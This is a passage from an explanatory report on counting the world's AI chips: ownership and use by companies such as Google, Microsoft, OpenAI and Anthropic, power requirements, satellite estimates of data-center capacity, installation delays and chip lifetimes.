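Spending figures can overlap in the same way. Crusoe's construction costs and Oracle's lease commitment are for the same building. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but much of that is rent for chips already included in cloud companies' capex. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller AI clouds and rents it out again, so three companies may report spending on the same chips.

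Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting by leaving out tenants of clusters it already counts under their operators. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which had added about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5%, to the total in its ownership data.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among buyers by combining Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers with analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-center products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-center revenue was 0.19 ÷ 0.88, or roughly 21%.

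A hyperscaler's share of the chips is slightly higher than its share of revenue because it pays less for each one. If hyperscalers make up half of the market and get a discount *d*:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − 0.5 × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Epoch AI raises hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%, based on discounts of 5% to 10%. For SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, it estimates chip counts from data center capacity instead. It assigns every Trainium chip to its designer, Amazon, as it does with Google's TPUs.

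| Owner, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 550,000 | 3% |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from longform.social's account of Epoch AI's data. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That share excludes smuggled Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

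### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so they don't appear in the table of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five AI developers used at the end of 2025:

| AI developer | H100 equivalents used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million to 2.55 million |
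| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 840,000 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 610,000 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 620,000 | 550,000 to 700,000 |

The owners' totals already include these 6.1 million H100 equivalents. For example, most of OpenAI's are counted under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind uses about a third of Google's total, and the rest serves cloud customers and Google's other products.

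The estimates of chip use start from power or spending rather than chip sales. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among types of Nvidia chip, using about 1,450 watts for each H100 and 2,090 for each GB200. These figures include the rest of the server and its network, and they yield a total of 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million.

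The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% as large. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

### How much power the chips would need

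If the world's data centers can't power all the chips that makers have delivered, some of those chips must be idle. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the 15 million H100 equivalents in its estimate would draw over 10 gigawatts at their maximum sustained power, counting only the chips themselves.

A data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. For a GB200, other computing equipment raises the power per chip by a factor of 1.74. Cooling and other building systems multiply that by about 1.2 at a hyperscaler and 1.4 elsewhere, for a combined factor of 2.1 to 2.4. Using a factor of 2.5, Epoch AI estimates that all chips sold by the end of 2025 require about 30 gigawatts, though the total would be 24 gigawatts with a factor of 2.

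Gartner (2026) estimates that all data centers together demanded 104 gigawatts of power in 2025. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* from the property firm JLL implies a similar total, since it says that adding nearly 100 gigawatts by 2030 would double world capacity. JLL also says AI made up about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025. If AI also used a quarter of the capacity, it had 25 to 26 gigawatts, enough to power at least five-sixths of the chips.

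That is reassuring but not very informative, because workloads aren't a measure of power. If AI's real share of capacity was 15%, more than a third of the chips would have had no power.

Gartner's forecast for 2026 allows a more recent comparison. It expects data centers to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity, and New Kerala (2026) reports that Gartner attributes 31% of consumption to AI servers:

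565 × 0.31 = 175 terawatt-hours, or an average of 20 gigawatts

AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, so an average draw of 20 gigawatts implies 25 to 33 gigawatts of capacity. Extending earlier sales growth gives about 30 million H100 equivalents delivered by mid-2026. If the newest 10 million need 10 to 12 gigawatts, all 30 million need 34 to 42 gigawatts.

The gap could come from chips waiting for power. But if Gartner's 31% covers the servers without their cooling, AI capacity would be 30 to 46 gigawatts and the gap could disappear.

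### Counting capacity from satellite images

Satellite images can show capacity at individual sites. Modern AI data centers need so much cooling that most have equipment outside, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity from the number and size of the fans:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, the method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It can also fail badly, as when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

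The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. The number of chips this can run depends on their efficiency. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has about 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Amazon's Trainium2 site in New Carlisle has about 790. Applying those ratios to all 99 sites gives 12 million to 19 million H100 equivalents.

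That range is probably the best direct evidence of installed chips, though cooling shows how many chips a building could run rather than how many it contains. When the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI also infers the type from its data on chip ownership, so the conversion into computing power isn't fully independent of chip sales.

The database has grown quickly:

- An earlier dataset of GPU clusters, which Pilz and colleagues described in 2025, covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to a summary of Epoch AI's documentation.
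- In November 2025, 13 American sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15% of those delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.
- In September 2026, 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.
- By December 3, 2026, coverage was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI calculated the 46% figure from its own estimate of chip sales, so dividing the capacity of the 99 sites by 46% would only return a version of that estimate, not an independent world total.

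### Are many delivered chips without power?

Gartner says that power availability now constrains AI capacity, which supports the claim that many delivered chips can't be switched on. But some delivered chips are always idle because installation takes time. When sales grow quickly, recent deliveries make up a large part of the total, so even a normal delay leaves millions of chips uninstalled.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the stock of operating chips by assuming that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold. The first row below adds a case with a shorter delay and the same pace of sales.

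| Delay after sale | H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 | Not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 18.5 million | 1.5 million (8%) |
| One quarter | 16 million | 4 million (20%) |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 8 million (40%) |

Some of the best evidence on the delay comes from CoreWeave, which reported in May 2025 that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it. Later that year it deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a data center. The second figure excludes any time the chips spent waiting for the building, which a power shortage would lengthen. Neither figure includes the time chips spend at a server assembler.

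Buyers have a good financial reason to install chips soon after delivery. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter of 2025, enough to power about 120,000 Blackwell chips. Buying that many chips a quarter early, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, would have tied up $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion. Nvidia's longer payment terms weaken this incentive.

CoreWeave's revenue suggests that the chips counted as installed were running. Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave's estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rents and 80% utilization, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. This comparison covers only one company and leaves out chips still in storage.

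Rental prices for GPUs also rose about 30% in early 2026, which makes a general surplus unlikely. The rise doesn't rule out a large stock of uninstalled chips, though, because a power shortage would make installed chips scarce and expensive to rent even if many new ones were in warehouses. The evidence supports a waiting stock of a few million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but it doesn't show how many were waiting for power rather than for ordinary installation.

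### How long chips stay in service

Fewer chips are working than were delivered, also because some have been retired. Epoch AI's totals don't subtract retired chips, but it thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

The effect depends on when makers sold the chips. Epoch AI's growth figures for 2025 imply that a stock of 20 million H100 equivalents contains about 13 million from 2025, 5 million from 2024 and 2 million from earlier years. If every chip retires at the end of the third or sixth year after its sale, this much of the 20 million survives:

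| End of year | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2027 | 13 million | 20 million |
| 2028 | None | just under 20 million |
| 2029 | None | 18 million |
| 2030 | None | 13 million |
| 2031 | None | None |

The faster sales grow, the less these losses matter. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, makers will sell about 324 million H100 equivalents from 2026 to 2028, and losing the older 20 million would reduce the total at the end of 2028 by only 6%. If sales instead stay at 13 million a year, a three-year life would reduce that total by a third, from about 60 million to 40 million. With a six-year life, almost nothing would have retired by then in either case.

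Companies may switch chips off before or after the end of the lives they use for depreciation. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no capacity in 2026, because demand for older GPUs remains strong. A shortage of power could lead owners to retire chips sooner. A hall with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 68,000 H100s, or about 48,000 GB200s with the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s. An owner that can't get more power could therefore increase its computing capacity by almost 80% by replacing working H100s with GB200s.
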